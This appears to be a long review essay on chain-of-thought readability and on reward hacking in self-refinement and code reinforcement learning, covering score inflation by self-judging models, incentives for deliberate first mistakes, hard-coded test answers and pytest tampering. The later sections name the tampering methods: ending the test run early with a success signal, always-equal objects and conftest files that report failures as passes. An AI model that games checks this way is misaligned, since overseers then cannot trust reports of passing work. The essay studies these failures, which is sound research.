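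*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) applies cognitive load theory to this kind of text. The theory distinguishes intrinsic load, the difficulty of the task itself, from extraneous load, the extra effort that poor presentation causes. In the fence problem, realising that 60 ÷ 5 gives the number of gaps rather than posts is intrinsic. Keeping track of which *n* is current is extraneous, because a direct solution would state only the final value. Self-corrections don't always fit just one category, though. A reviewer can also learn from step 6 that the model identified a common mistake, which the direct solution would not show.

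### What readers struggled with

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to read a chain of thought that contained errors. In an online survey, the participants had to understand the reasoning, find the wrong steps and work out what had caused the errors. They were 21 to 31 years old, and eight of them said they sometimes or often read chains of thought in their own work.

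Many readers found the chains of thought overwhelming, describing them as too long, repetitive and badly organised, and some wanted a summary. Four of the nine said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues link this difficulty to places where the reasoning corrected itself, branched, or changed an earlier step. One of the four also complained of abrupt jumps between statements, which can happen without any self-correction.

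Repetition was a nuisance, but one participant also used it to decide where to look for errors, taking repetitive passages as a sign that the model was having difficulty.

The survey was small, and most participants were students or researchers. It shows that practised readers struggle with this kind of text, but it can't show how much of the struggle comes from reflection, because no comparison group read the same solution without its corrections.

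The team then built ReasonDiag, a tool that draws a chain of thought as a diagram, with lines from each step to the steps that depend on it. An example from its trials shows the difficulty readers face. A mathematics undergraduate examined a 97-step calculation that a model had carried out digit by digit. After a borrowing mistake, the model kept reaching impossible values, such as a digit equal to 10, and each time it went back to adjust the earlier digits. Some of these repairs worked, but the final answer still rested on a step where the model had written that it would borrow from the thousands column but left that digit unchanged.

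The other example was a baseball question, which DeepSeek-R1 answered partly from memory. It first gave a player's statistics with remarks such as "but I'm not sure". In later steps it repeated them as fact, although it had found no new evidence. Someone who read only the later steps would miss the doubt. The model also gathered facts about another player, Roy White, but dropped him without making the comparison the question required.

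Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag in interviews of about 50 minutes. On a seven-point scale, they rated it 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps, but only 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. One participant said that once many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which steps they connected. Nobody did the same tasks with plain text, so the ratings don't show how much effort the tool saved.

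Automatic error detection doesn't remove the burden either. ReasonDiag's detector caught about 80% of the errors that human annotators had marked in 13 chains of thought, including errors that the model later corrected. But only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. Of the false alarms, 44% came from a single early misjudgement spreading to every later step that relied on it.

Many ordinary users never see the raw text of a model's reasoning. A survey by Chen, Sritharan and colleagues found that in March 2026 the chat interfaces of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed summaries of the reasoning, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed all of it. A summary spares the reader most of the backtracking, but it may hide where the model changed its conclusion.

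### Whether a weaker model can follow the reasoning

A developer with millions of chains of thought to check will probably give most of them to a smaller, cheaper model. Roytburg and colleagues studied what makes reasoning easy for such a model to use, collecting 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law school admission tests.

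They used three measures of efficiency:

- **Length** is the number of tokens or sentences.
- **Redundancy** is the share of sentences that nearly repeat an earlier one. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and counts a sentence as redundant if its similarity to any earlier sentence exceeds 0.85, where 1 is identical.
- **Backtracking** is the number of steps at which a language model judged that the reasoning had changed direction or abandoned an approach. The judge was told to ignore minor arithmetic corrections, so this measure would probably miss some of the revisions in the fence example.

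Two people checked the backtracking counts on a sample of 60 chains. They broadly agreed with the judge on which chains had more backtracking, but agreed much less often on the exact number of steps.

The fourth measure, transfer utility, tests whether a weaker model can continue an incomplete chain of thought. The researchers cut each chain after every third sentence and gave each opening part to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B. Each small model could write up to 1,024 more tokens before a program graded its answer. Transfer utility is the small models' average accuracy across all the cutting points. If a small model were right 20% of the time after a quarter of the reasoning, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 100% at the end, the score would be 55%. A high score means the information comes early and in a form the small model can use.

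Here are the overall ranks of seven of the twelve models, with 1 the best:

| Model | Shortest | Least redundant | Least backtracking | Best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 10 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 12 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | 9 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| Magistral-Small | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

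The two kinds of measure mostly give conflicting results. Longer chains of thought tended to be more useful to the small models, with a correlation of 0.68 across models and datasets. Concise models probably skip steps that a weaker model needs. On average, Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens per problem and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716.

Length doesn't fully explain the ranking. When Roytburg and colleagues adjusted the transfer scores for length, the new ranking still had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. The ranking also stayed similar when they left out every opening part that already contained the correct answer, so the small models weren't just copying it.

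Across the overall ranks of the twelve models, transfer correlates much more weakly with backtracking (about 0.3) than with length (about 0.8). Models that backtracked more did slightly better on transfer, but with only twelve models, a correlation of 0.3 could easily be chance. These results give no sign that backtracking makes reasoning harder for a small model to use.

The paper's abstract overstates the results when it says that the highest-performing models rank lowest for transfer. GPT-OSS-120B fits that description, with the best accuracy and the second-worst transfer score. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, the next most accurate after the two GPT-OSS models, came first and third for transfer.

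The researchers also tested whether small models could check a solution as well as continue one, by asking them to judge whether complete chains of thought were correct. Some of the wrong chains were natural failures, and in others Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted an error and carried it through to the conclusion. For mathematics, Phi-3-Mini less often marked correct chains as wrong when they came from models with high transfer scores, and the correlation was about 0.9 for both kinds of error.

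QwQ-32B, which ranked worst for backtracking, was the easiest model to check on natural mathematical errors. The monitor, Phi-3-Mini, had an F1 score of 0.89 on QwQ-32B's reasoning and 0.47 on GPT-OSS-120B's. (F1 combines the share of wrong chains caught with the share of flagged chains that were actually wrong.) Visible doubt may have helped by hinting that an answer was wrong. However, clear steps don't help much if the monitor lacks the facts to check them. On the science questions, Phi-3-Mini did little better than chance overall, and the advantage of high-transfer models disappeared once the researchers accounted for length.

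The transfer test used only problems that all the large models had solved, and the researchers capped each response at 8,192 tokens. The test therefore left out the hard problems on which models are likely to backtrack the longest. Roytburg and colleagues also didn't test human readers, and repetition may hinder people more than it hinders a small model.

### When the words stop making sense

In the fence example, the reader understands every sentence but may lose track of which ones still apply. Other chains of thought are hard to read because the words themselves make no sense. Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, have seen this in OpenAI models. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* gives "parted disclaim marinade" as an example of the phrases they found.

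In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) looked for the same behaviour in 14 models. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed random words, nonsensical phrases and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave a coherent final answer. Claude models were more legible. Reasoning was less legible on harder questions, and among models trained in similar ways, the larger ones tended to be less legible. Cutting the reasoning off where it became illegible reduced accuracy by 53%, which Jose took as a sign that the illegible text helped the models answer correctly.

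The DeepSeek-R1 result did not replicate when the blogger nostalgebraist ran the same code using a different company's hosted version of the model. Jose had given 100 graduate-level science questions to R1 without the answer choices, collected three attempts at each, and used GPT-4o to score the reasoning for illegibility. The average score was 4.30. In nostalgebraist's run, described in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the average was 2.30 and no attempt scored above 5. The original paper reported that 29.4% of attempts scored at least 7, although nostalgebraist could find only 20.3% in the published data.

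With the second company, the share of wrong answers fell from 40.3% to 28.8%, and from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. This improvement suggests that the second company was not running a weaker or more heavily compressed version of R1. Both companies also appear to have stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision. The most likely explanation is that the first company had set R1 up incorrectly, which damaged both its reasoning and its answers.

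In reply, Jose accepted that faulty hosting had contaminated the results and that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Jose thought the findings for QwQ, the model used in the cutting experiment, were less likely to depend on the host, but wasn't confident. Even if QwQ was running properly, cutting a chain of thought where it becomes illegible also removes any legible reasoning that comes later, so the fall in accuracy doesn't establish that the gibberish was useful.

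*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes a second failed attempt to reproduce the R1 result, another run of the original code in which the least legible chain of thought scored 5. Each sentence in that chain, a chemistry solution, makes sense, but the model interrupts itself throughout with "wait" and "but careful". It works out the final compound, then goes through all four reactions again and reaches the same compound. After repeatedly noting that the question may not require the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement, it begins a long discussion of it.

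GPT-4o gave this ordinary but tiring-to-read reflection the highest illegibility score in the batch. The same post found that switching languages and expressing confusion also raised the score, even when the text remained coherent, and that different grading models gave different scores for the same prompt. A high score can therefore mean that the text is nonsense or only that the model repeatedly revises its reasoning.

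### Language drift during training

The hosting error explains most of R1's gibberish, but training can still change how a model uses language. Sullivan and Koller (2026) call this change language drift and investigate it in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. A mild example, in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, is "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge.

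They define drift as the average distance between what people would write in response to a prompt and what the model writes:

LD(π) = E*ₓ* [ *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *P*<sub>human</sub>(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*) ) ]

Here π is the model, *x* is a prompt and *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both distributions cover the reasoning and the answer together. The divergence becomes very large when the model almost never produces something that people produce.

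Sullivan and Koller prove three results from this definition. Supervised training, in which a model imitates example solutions, sets a finite limit on drift because the examples stay the same. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer sets no such limit, since the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't reduce the reward. Finally, any fixed limit on drift also lowers the highest reward a model could reach.

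The third result doesn't prove that better models must become less readable. Suppose people answer a question wrongly 10% of the time, and a model writes exactly the reasoning that people would write. If the model is wrong once in a thousand attempts, its drift is about 0.37. If it is wrong once in a million, its drift is about 1.06. The drift keeps growing as errors become rarer, even though the reasoning stays just as readable. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that a change in the answers alone can produce the drift in their proof, but they argue that if human-like reasoning used to lead to a wrong answer and now leads to a right one, its meaning must have shifted. That may be true on problems people can't solve, but it hardly applies to problems where people's mistakes are occasional slips.

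Their experiments test readability more directly. They trained three base models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, using supervised learning for some copies and reinforcement learning for others. They repeated each kind of training five times per model. They then gave three other small models part of each chain of thought, without the question, and had them predict the answer it was leading to.

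Sullivan and Koller found that the Llama and Gemma models' reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, even when they compared versions with similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning, which suggests that the copies had changed in different ways. In one example, a Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog.

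Sullivan and Koller think drift happens when a model has to learn something new. Before training, Qwen could already solve many of the problems, but it kept writing after it had given its answer, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma could solve very few. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests on three small models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting ability. The supervised copies had also learned from worked solutions, which may have made their reasoning unusually easy to follow. The comparison with them therefore doesn't show how much reinforcement learning reduced the models' original legibility.

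These experiments limited responses to 256 tokens, roughly a long paragraph. That left little room for repeated self-correction, so something else probably caused the difference in legibility.

### Reflection, length and training

Of the readability problems, broken links between premises and conclusions are the most clearly due to reflection. The fence example has this problem in only eight lines, so shortening a chain of thought won't necessarily fix it. However, there is little evidence from human readers, and no study here gave them the same solution with and without its corrections.

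Fatigue has more to do with length, and much of the length isn't reflection. In the mathematics experiments by Kang and colleagues, rechecking after the first answer made up less than half the text, though some of the rest would have been earlier self-correction. Longer reasoning also doesn't always contain more backtracking. On competition mathematics, OpenReasoning-32B wrote an average of 4,471 tokens and backtracked 1.8 times, while Qwen3-8B wrote 2,377 tokens and backtracked 6.3 times. Extra length seems to take people more effort to read, whereas it often helped the small models in Roytburg and colleagues' tests.

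Strange vocabulary and shifted meanings come from either training or a badly configured server. Training can also make reasoning longer and more reflective, as it did with R1-Zero, so a developer who notices a model's reasoning becoming harder to read during training can't assume that self-correction is the cause.

The way to make reasoning easier to read depends on why it is hard to follow. If the problem is repeated reflection, marking each value that a later step replaces would help. If the problem is length, a summary can help. Neither helps much once a model uses familiar words in unfamiliar ways, because whoever marks or summarises the text may misread it too.

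## What happens when a model revises against its own score

A model rechecks its work within a single chain of thought without receiving a score. A self-refinement loop can add a score, and the model then revises its draft to raise it. When the same model also does the scoring, the score can rise even if the draft gets no better or gets worse.

### One loop, round by round

Suppose a student wants to improve an application essay about a summer job. A program prompts a language model to act as a judge, and it gives the essay 6 out of 10 and recommends more vivid detail. The program passes the essay, score and advice to a second copy of the same model, which acts as the author and adds a description of dawn shimmering over the car park. Because the new draft includes the recommended detail, the judge raises the score to 8. It then recommends a stronger ending, and the program repeats the process.

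Each score is the sum of two parts, *S* = *Q* + *E*, where *Q* is the quality a careful reader would find and *E* is the judge's error. The author sees only *S* and the judge's advice. If the first draft has *Q* = 6 and *E* = 0, and the second has *Q* = 5.5 and *E* = 2.5, the score rises from 6 to 8 even though the essay is worse. The author can cause this unintentionally by following advice from a judge that overrates imagery such as shimmering dawns.

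The model's weights don't change while it revises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) lists three things an optimiser can change to exploit a faulty score: the weights, the choice among several outputs, and the text of a lasting prompt. Only changing the weights requires training.

### The essay experiment

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, ran such a loop on 23 college application essays written by people. Each essay went through five rounds of revision. GPT-3.5 both revised and scored the essays in one set of runs, and GPT-4 did both in another. The judge and paid human raters used the same rubric, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style, plus an overall score from 1 to 10. Three people graded each draft, and no rater saw two drafts from the same sequence of revisions. They also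 used an "offline" judge, the same model with the same rubric, which was given one draft at a time and none of the earlier conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which scores from both the human raters and the judge in the loop kept rising.

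Pan and colleagues also varied how many previous rounds each role could see. When the author and judge saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was larger with three rounds visible than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was not statistically significant.

Their explanation is that the two roles share the same weaknesses, so the drafts drift towards text that both misjudge. This is harder to accept as the full explanation because the offline judge had the same weaknesses and still graded the drafts much as people did, so something in the conversation must have contributed. The judge may give credit when it sees its own advice followed, but that wouldn't explain why unequal histories shrank the gap. With only 23 essays, there may also still be a gap where the difference isn't statistically significant.

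GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but less so, and the human ratings of its later drafts trended upwards. A stronger model may be less prone to the problem, but comparing two models can't establish that.

### The same gap on problems with right answers

Essay quality is partly a matter of taste, so later experiments looked for the same effect in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a small Qwen3 model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and judge them by reading them. Zhou then picked the program the judge rated highest for each problem. Without any training, choosing from 16 candidates instead of one widened the gap between the judge's approval rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the true pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

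In another experiment, Zhou had a larger Qwen3 model answer grade-school mathematics problems and judge its answers without seeing the correct ones, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. After two rounds, the share of answers judged correct had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The pass rate depends on three quantities:

*p* = *a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*

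*a* is the model's accuracy, *m* is the share of right answers the judge rejects, and *f* is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Training left *a* almost unchanged and raised *f* from 65% to about 91%. The gap between *p* and *a* cannot exceed 1 − *a*, so a model that is usually right has little room to inflate its score. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's reasoning. When a model of the same size could reason normally, the gap was about 9 points instead of 74.

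A panel of judges from three model families didn't solve the problem. Even when all three had to agree, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 44% to 65%. A judge that Zhou only told to recompute the answer accepted 72% of the wrong ones, while a judge that had to write down its own answer before comparing accepted 1.2%. This only helps if the judge can work out the answer itself. On the coding task, committing to an answer first cut an 8-billion-parameter judge's gap from 38 points to 23, but widened the small model's gap from 59 to 64.

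*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a model whose self-assigned reward kept rising late in training while its accuracy collapsed. Supplying the true answer for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that the quality of the evaluator limits how much any such loop can achieve. Zhou's results suggest that developers can easily overestimate that limit. The original judge, held fixed, made many more mistakes on the trained model's answers than on the untrained model's, so its accuracy on ordinary work was a poor guide to its accuracy once a model had optimised against it.

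### Training a model to correct itself

A developer could instead try to train the model to revise well. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, first measured how a model revised without such training. Gemini 1.5 Flash got 52.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems right on its first attempt. When the researchers asked it to fix any error, without saying whether there was one, its accuracy fell to 41.4%. The revisions corrected 4.6% of the answers and made 15.8% wrong that had been right.

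Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second attempt improved both attempts but did not increase the gain from the first to the second. The model learned to give a good first answer and then repeat it. Kumar and colleagues point out that improving a weak first answer can earn the same reward on the training problems as getting the first answer right and leaving it alone. The reward therefore does not favour revision. The confirmatory rechecks common in reasoning models may have a similar origin.

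Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises changes to the first, so the model practises revising the mistakes it normally makes. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the revision:

*b* = *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Each *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *α* was 10. The bonus is therefore 10 for correcting a mistake, −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 if correctness doesn't change.

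After this training, accuracy in mathematics rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The gain was only 2.6 points without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. An older Gemini model trained on code improved from 52.4% to 64.6% on HumanEval. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of revision. When they gave it ten attempts at each problem, including the first, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then levelled off.

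### When a deliberate first mistake would pay

A bonus for improvement gives a model an incentive to start badly. The model wouldn't need to plan this, since training strengthens whatever pattern earns more reward. Whether starting badly earns more depends on how the training assigns credit.

Leaving aside a penalty for drifting from the original model, the paper's main formula gives the two attempts a total reward of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + *α*(*r*₂ − *r*₁). Two right answers score 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 1 + *α*. If the model could always fix a deliberate mistake, making one would therefore score higher whenever *α* is above 1. With *α* at 10, it would score 11 instead of 2, and it would still score higher on average if the model fixed the mistake only one time in five.

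The appendix closes this loophole. It states that each attempt received credit only for its own reward, which amounts to a discount factor *γ* of zero. For any *γ*, the first attempt's total credit is:

- 1 + *γ* if both attempts are right
- *γ*(1 + *α*) if the first is wrong and the second is right

The mistake increases the total reward only if *γα* is greater than 1. With *γ* at zero it never does, but with *α* at 10, any *γ* above 0.1 would have been enough. Kumar and colleagues tried *γ* = 0.8 with *α* = 1, which puts the product at 0.8, below the threshold, and the model went back to empty revisions.

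The results show no sign of deliberate mistakes. First-attempt accuracy in mathematics rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. On HumanEval it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of only about two of the 164 problems.

This way of assigning credit also means that the bonus, in effect, gives the second attempt much more weight in training. Because *r*₁ is already settled when the model writes its revision, the bonus makes a right revision worth 11 more than a wrong one, instead of 1 more, whether the first attempt succeeded or failed.

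### Two systems that revise code

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to alternate between writing a program and testing it. In each testing turn, the model writes test cases, a Python interpreter runs them, and the results go into the prompt for the next attempt. The first program is rewarded in proportion to the share of the official tests it passes, and the reward for each later program is the change in that share. The reward for a testing turn is the fraction of its tests that agree with a known correct solution. The model also earns rewards for the final program and for using the right format.

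ReVeal has two main safeguards. A program gets no turn-level credit for the testing that follows it, because otherwise the model could write trivial code that is easy to test. During training, the system also discards any test that the known solution fails, so a bad test can't mislead the next revision. A valid test may still be useless. The model could earn the full validity score by copying an example from the problem statement. However, a testing turn also shares the credit for any improvement in the next program, which gives the model some reason to write tests that find bugs.

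On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming problems, the model's accuracy rose from 36.9% after one turn to 42.4% after nineteen, though it had trained with at most three. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single attempt reached 36.5%. Most of the gain seems to come from having a loop that runs code, and little from the turn-by-turn rewards. In a comparison using a different starting model, single-attempt training scored 33.9%, the ReVeal loop with only a final reward scored 37.5%, and the loop with the full set of turn-by-turn rewards scored 38.0%.

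Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *ReflexiCoder*, took the interpreter away. Their 8-billion-parameter model writes a program, reflects on it and writes a revised version, all in one response and without running anything. Tests score every version during training only. The reward has several parts:

- The response earns nothing unless its sections are in the right format.
- A final program that passes every test earns a bonus, which shrinks as the number of reflections grows.
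- Improvements between versions add to the reward. Declines subtract from it, as does failing to improve a faulty program.
- A further penalty applies after more than five reflections.

The table compares how the three systems would reward two attempts that each either pass or fail completely. The SCoRe column shows the simple sum, which Kumar and colleagues avoided. The ReVeal column adds only the code rewards, and the ReflexiCoder column uses its paper's settings.

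| First and second attempt | SCoRe, if summed | ReVeal | ReflexiCoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail, then pass | 11 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Pass, then pass | 2 | 5 | 2.51 |
| Fail, then fail | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Pass, then fail | −9 | 0 | −0.25 |

In ReVeal, a model gains nothing by starting badly, because the first score plus the improvement, *r*₁ + (*r*₂ − *r*₁), equals the second score, *r*₂. ReflexiCoder gives about 50% more reward for failing and then fixing the program than for getting it right and confirming it. It also uses GRPO, which gives every part of a response the same credit, so the reward for the repair also reinforces the faulty first program. With these settings, a deliberate mistake would increase the expected reward if the model could fix it more than about 59% of the time. By the paper's own numbers, the best-rewarded response starts with a faulty program, although Jiang, Shen and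 colleagues state that it starts with a correct one.

That is a flaw in the incentive, but there's no evidence that the model exploited it. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy rose from 37.75% for the original model to 52.21% for the trained one without its reflection prompt, and to 54.12% with the prompt. But the incentive applied only when the prompt was on, so the relevant figure is how often the first program passes under that prompt. A reader couldn't tell from the model's output whether it had exploited the flaw, because a deliberate bug and an accidental one would lead to the same reflection and repair.

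Little of the improvement came from reflection at the time of use, since better first programs account for 14.5 of the 16.4 points gained. With the prompt on, the model reflected exactly once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of 1,140 problems in a harder benchmark, so it evidently wasn't reflecting more when a problem was harder. The reward for a correct final program is highest with one reflection, so the model may simply have learned to reflect once, though Jiang, Shen and colleagues call this behavior disciplined.

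### More checking, but more lenient

Training can make a model check its work more often without making it better at spotting mistakes. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studied this in models with 1 million to 16 million parameters, which learned only multiplication or Sudoku. After each step, the model labels its work right or wrong, and it retries any step it labels wrong.

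Their theory shows that the checker doesn't have to be good. Let *μ* be the chance that a proposed step is right, *e*₋ the chance that the checker rejects a right step, and *e*₊ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. With unlimited retries, the chance that an accepted step is right is:

*μ*(1 − *e*₋) ÷ [ *μ*(1 − *e*₋) + (1 − *μ*)*e*₊ ]

This is greater than *μ* whenever *e*₋ + *e*₊ is less than 1, meaning the checker beats random guessing. Suppose 80% of proposed steps are right, and the checker rejects 30% of right steps and accepts 40% of wrong ones. Then 87.5% of accepted steps are right. Over five steps, the chance of a fully correct solution rises from 33% to 51%, but the solution takes about eight attempts instead of five.

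Yu and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning with a reward for correct final answers. Accuracy improved on problems like those in training but barely changed on harder ones. In multiplication, the models rejected fewer correct steps but accepted more wrong ones, so they had become more lenient without reliably getting better at telling the two apart. This is probably because each wrongly rejected step uses up one of a limited number of attempts, and a model can reduce these rejections by accepting more steps.

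In a version where checking was optional, training also made the models check more often, but only when the researchers made the models' sampling more random. A developer who counted checks would have seen this as progress. These models are tiny and use no natural language, so the same trade-off may not occur in large ones, but the experiment shows that how often a model checks can change independently of how accurately it checks.

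### Evidence from outside the model

Running a program gives the model information that rereading it doesn't. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), four models spent four hours improving solutions to hard optimisation problems, receiving a score from an outside evaluator after every attempt. Average performance rose by more than 400 points, and the best model, o4-mini-high, reached 1,520. Some of that gain would have come from the extra attempts alone. Even so, the result differs greatly from that of the untrained Gemini model, which lost 11 points when it relied only on its own judgement.

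ReVeal relies partly on outside feedback and partly on the model's own judgment. The interpreter accurately shows what a program does, but the model writes the tests that define what it should do. During training, ReVeal uses a known solution to filter out mistaken tests. In use there is no such solution, and the system treats every test as valid. A model that misunderstands the problem could then write a wrong program that passes its own wrong test.

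Outside evidence can also be wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 184 programming problems and swapped the expected outputs of two tests in each. After every attempt, the model received one test that its program had failed, which could be one of the altered ones. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, lost accuracy over successive revisions, although Claude had improved steadily when the tests were correct. Most often, the models attributed the failure to misreading the problem and rewrote a working program to solve a different one.

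The paper calls this in-context reward hacking, although much of it looks more like misplaced trust. A person might also change working code if a supposedly official test failed. More worryingly, the number of these bad edits rose from 229 to 855 in one 8-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning on code. About half of the 855 were hard-coded answers to particular tests, which are difficult to explain as a misunderstanding.

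Adding misleading tests to the training data cut the total to 85. On the problems with altered tests, the model's accuracy rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight revisions, whereas without this data it had fallen from 47.0% to 41.4%. Accuracy dropped slightly on LiveCodeBench, where the feedback was sound, apparently because the model now acted on it too rarely.

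## How test-based rewards reinforce narrow heuristics in code models

In the COBALT experiments, one small model hard-coded the answers to particular tests more often after reinforcement learning on code. This can happen without anyone deliberately rewarding hard-coding, because a test-based reward depends only on whether the program passes. Training therefore reinforces writing any kind of program that passes, even one that would fail on almost every other input.

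### A leap-year function and its tests

Suppose a developer asks a model for a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. A leap year is divisible by four, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400, so 2000 was a leap year and 1900 was not. The training tests check 2023, 2024 and 2000. In four rollouts, the model writes four different programs:

- one that applies the full rule
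- one that checks only whether the year is divisible by four
- a lookup table that holds the answers for 2023, 2024 and 2000 and raises an error for any other year
- a broken program that calls every year a leap year

The broken program fails on 2023 and the others pass. With a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, the mean reward is 0.75. The simple form of GRPO therefore gives the broken program an advantage of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75 and gives every passing program, including both the lookup table and the correct rule, the same advantage of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25.

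If the developer adds 1900 to the tests, only the full rule passes. The mean reward falls to 0.25, so the full rule gets +0.75 and the other three programs get −0.25 each. The final column of the table gives the results when the reward is instead the share of tests passed, as in ReVeal.

| Program | Three tests | 1900 added | 1900 added, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | +0.25 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
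| Divisible by four | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Lookup table | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Every year is a leap year | −0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Partial credit gives a model something to learn from when no program passes every test. Here, however, it removes the penalty for both narrow rules, because each passes three of the four tests, which is also the group average.

One extra test can also miss a shortcut by chance. The lookup table fails on 1900 only because it raises an error. If it returned "not a leap year" for every unlisted year, it would pass, and the developer would need to test an unlisted leap year, such as 1996, to catch the shortcut.

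A better test also can't teach the model a rule it never tries. If all four rollouts used the divisible-by-four rule, they would all pass the original tests and all fail the new ones, so every advantage would be zero in both cases. The model's starting habits matter even when it sometimes writes the correct rule. If it writes the divisible-by-four rule three times as often as the full rule, training on the original tests will reinforce the divisible-by-four rule three times as often. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general point that how likely a pattern was before training affects how likely it is afterwards.

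### Mistakes, special cases and tampering

The divisible-by-four rule is a wrong generalisation that a person could easily write in good faith. It gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099. The lookup table is special-casing, because it lists the tested inputs instead of implementing the rule. Both fail on some untested inputs, so a wider set of tests can catch either.

A program can also tamper with the evaluator. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) studied three ways of doing this with pytest, a common tool for running Python tests. The code can end the test run early with a signal that means success. It can return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so that every comparison with an expected answer succeeds. Or it can add a configuration file, called conftest, that makes pytest report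 failed tests as passes.

Adding tests doesn't stop tampering and can reinforce it. Suppose the fourth leap-year program returns an object that compares equal to everything, instead of calling every year a leap year. On the original three tests, all four programs pass and every advantage is zero. Once the developer adds a test for 1900, only the program with the full rule and the tampering program pass, and each gets an advantage of +0.5.

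Changing how the check runs helps. Hu and colleagues audited programs with a stricter evaluator, which blocked all three tricks by calling the function in a separate process and comparing its output with the expected answer as text. But it used the same test inputs, so it couldn't catch special-casing, and most passes by the Qwen models in the study came from hard-coded test cases.

None of these shortcuts requires intent. A model could use the divisible-by-four rule just because it learned the wrong rule for leap years. A lookup table requires information about the tests, but a model might copy visible examples into its code because training has reinforced the habit. Tampering is harder to explain without intent, because an always-equal object has nothing to do with leap years and works only because of how the checker compares answers, but the model could still be reproducing code it has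 seen elsewhere. To show intent, a researcher would need evidence that the model took the shortcut because of what it believed about the checker.

### How often tests accept wrong code

The tests in the leap-year example are weak by design. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined how common weak tests are in practice, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. For each task, a language model received the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the developers' own fix. It then proposed up to three patches intended to pass the tests without fixing the bug.

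Rajan ran the patches and discarded any that matched the developers' fix. Another model wrote a short program to compare each remaining patch with that fix on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch behaved differently from the fix.

| Attacker | Tasks with any difference | Tasks with a difference on an input the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
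| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

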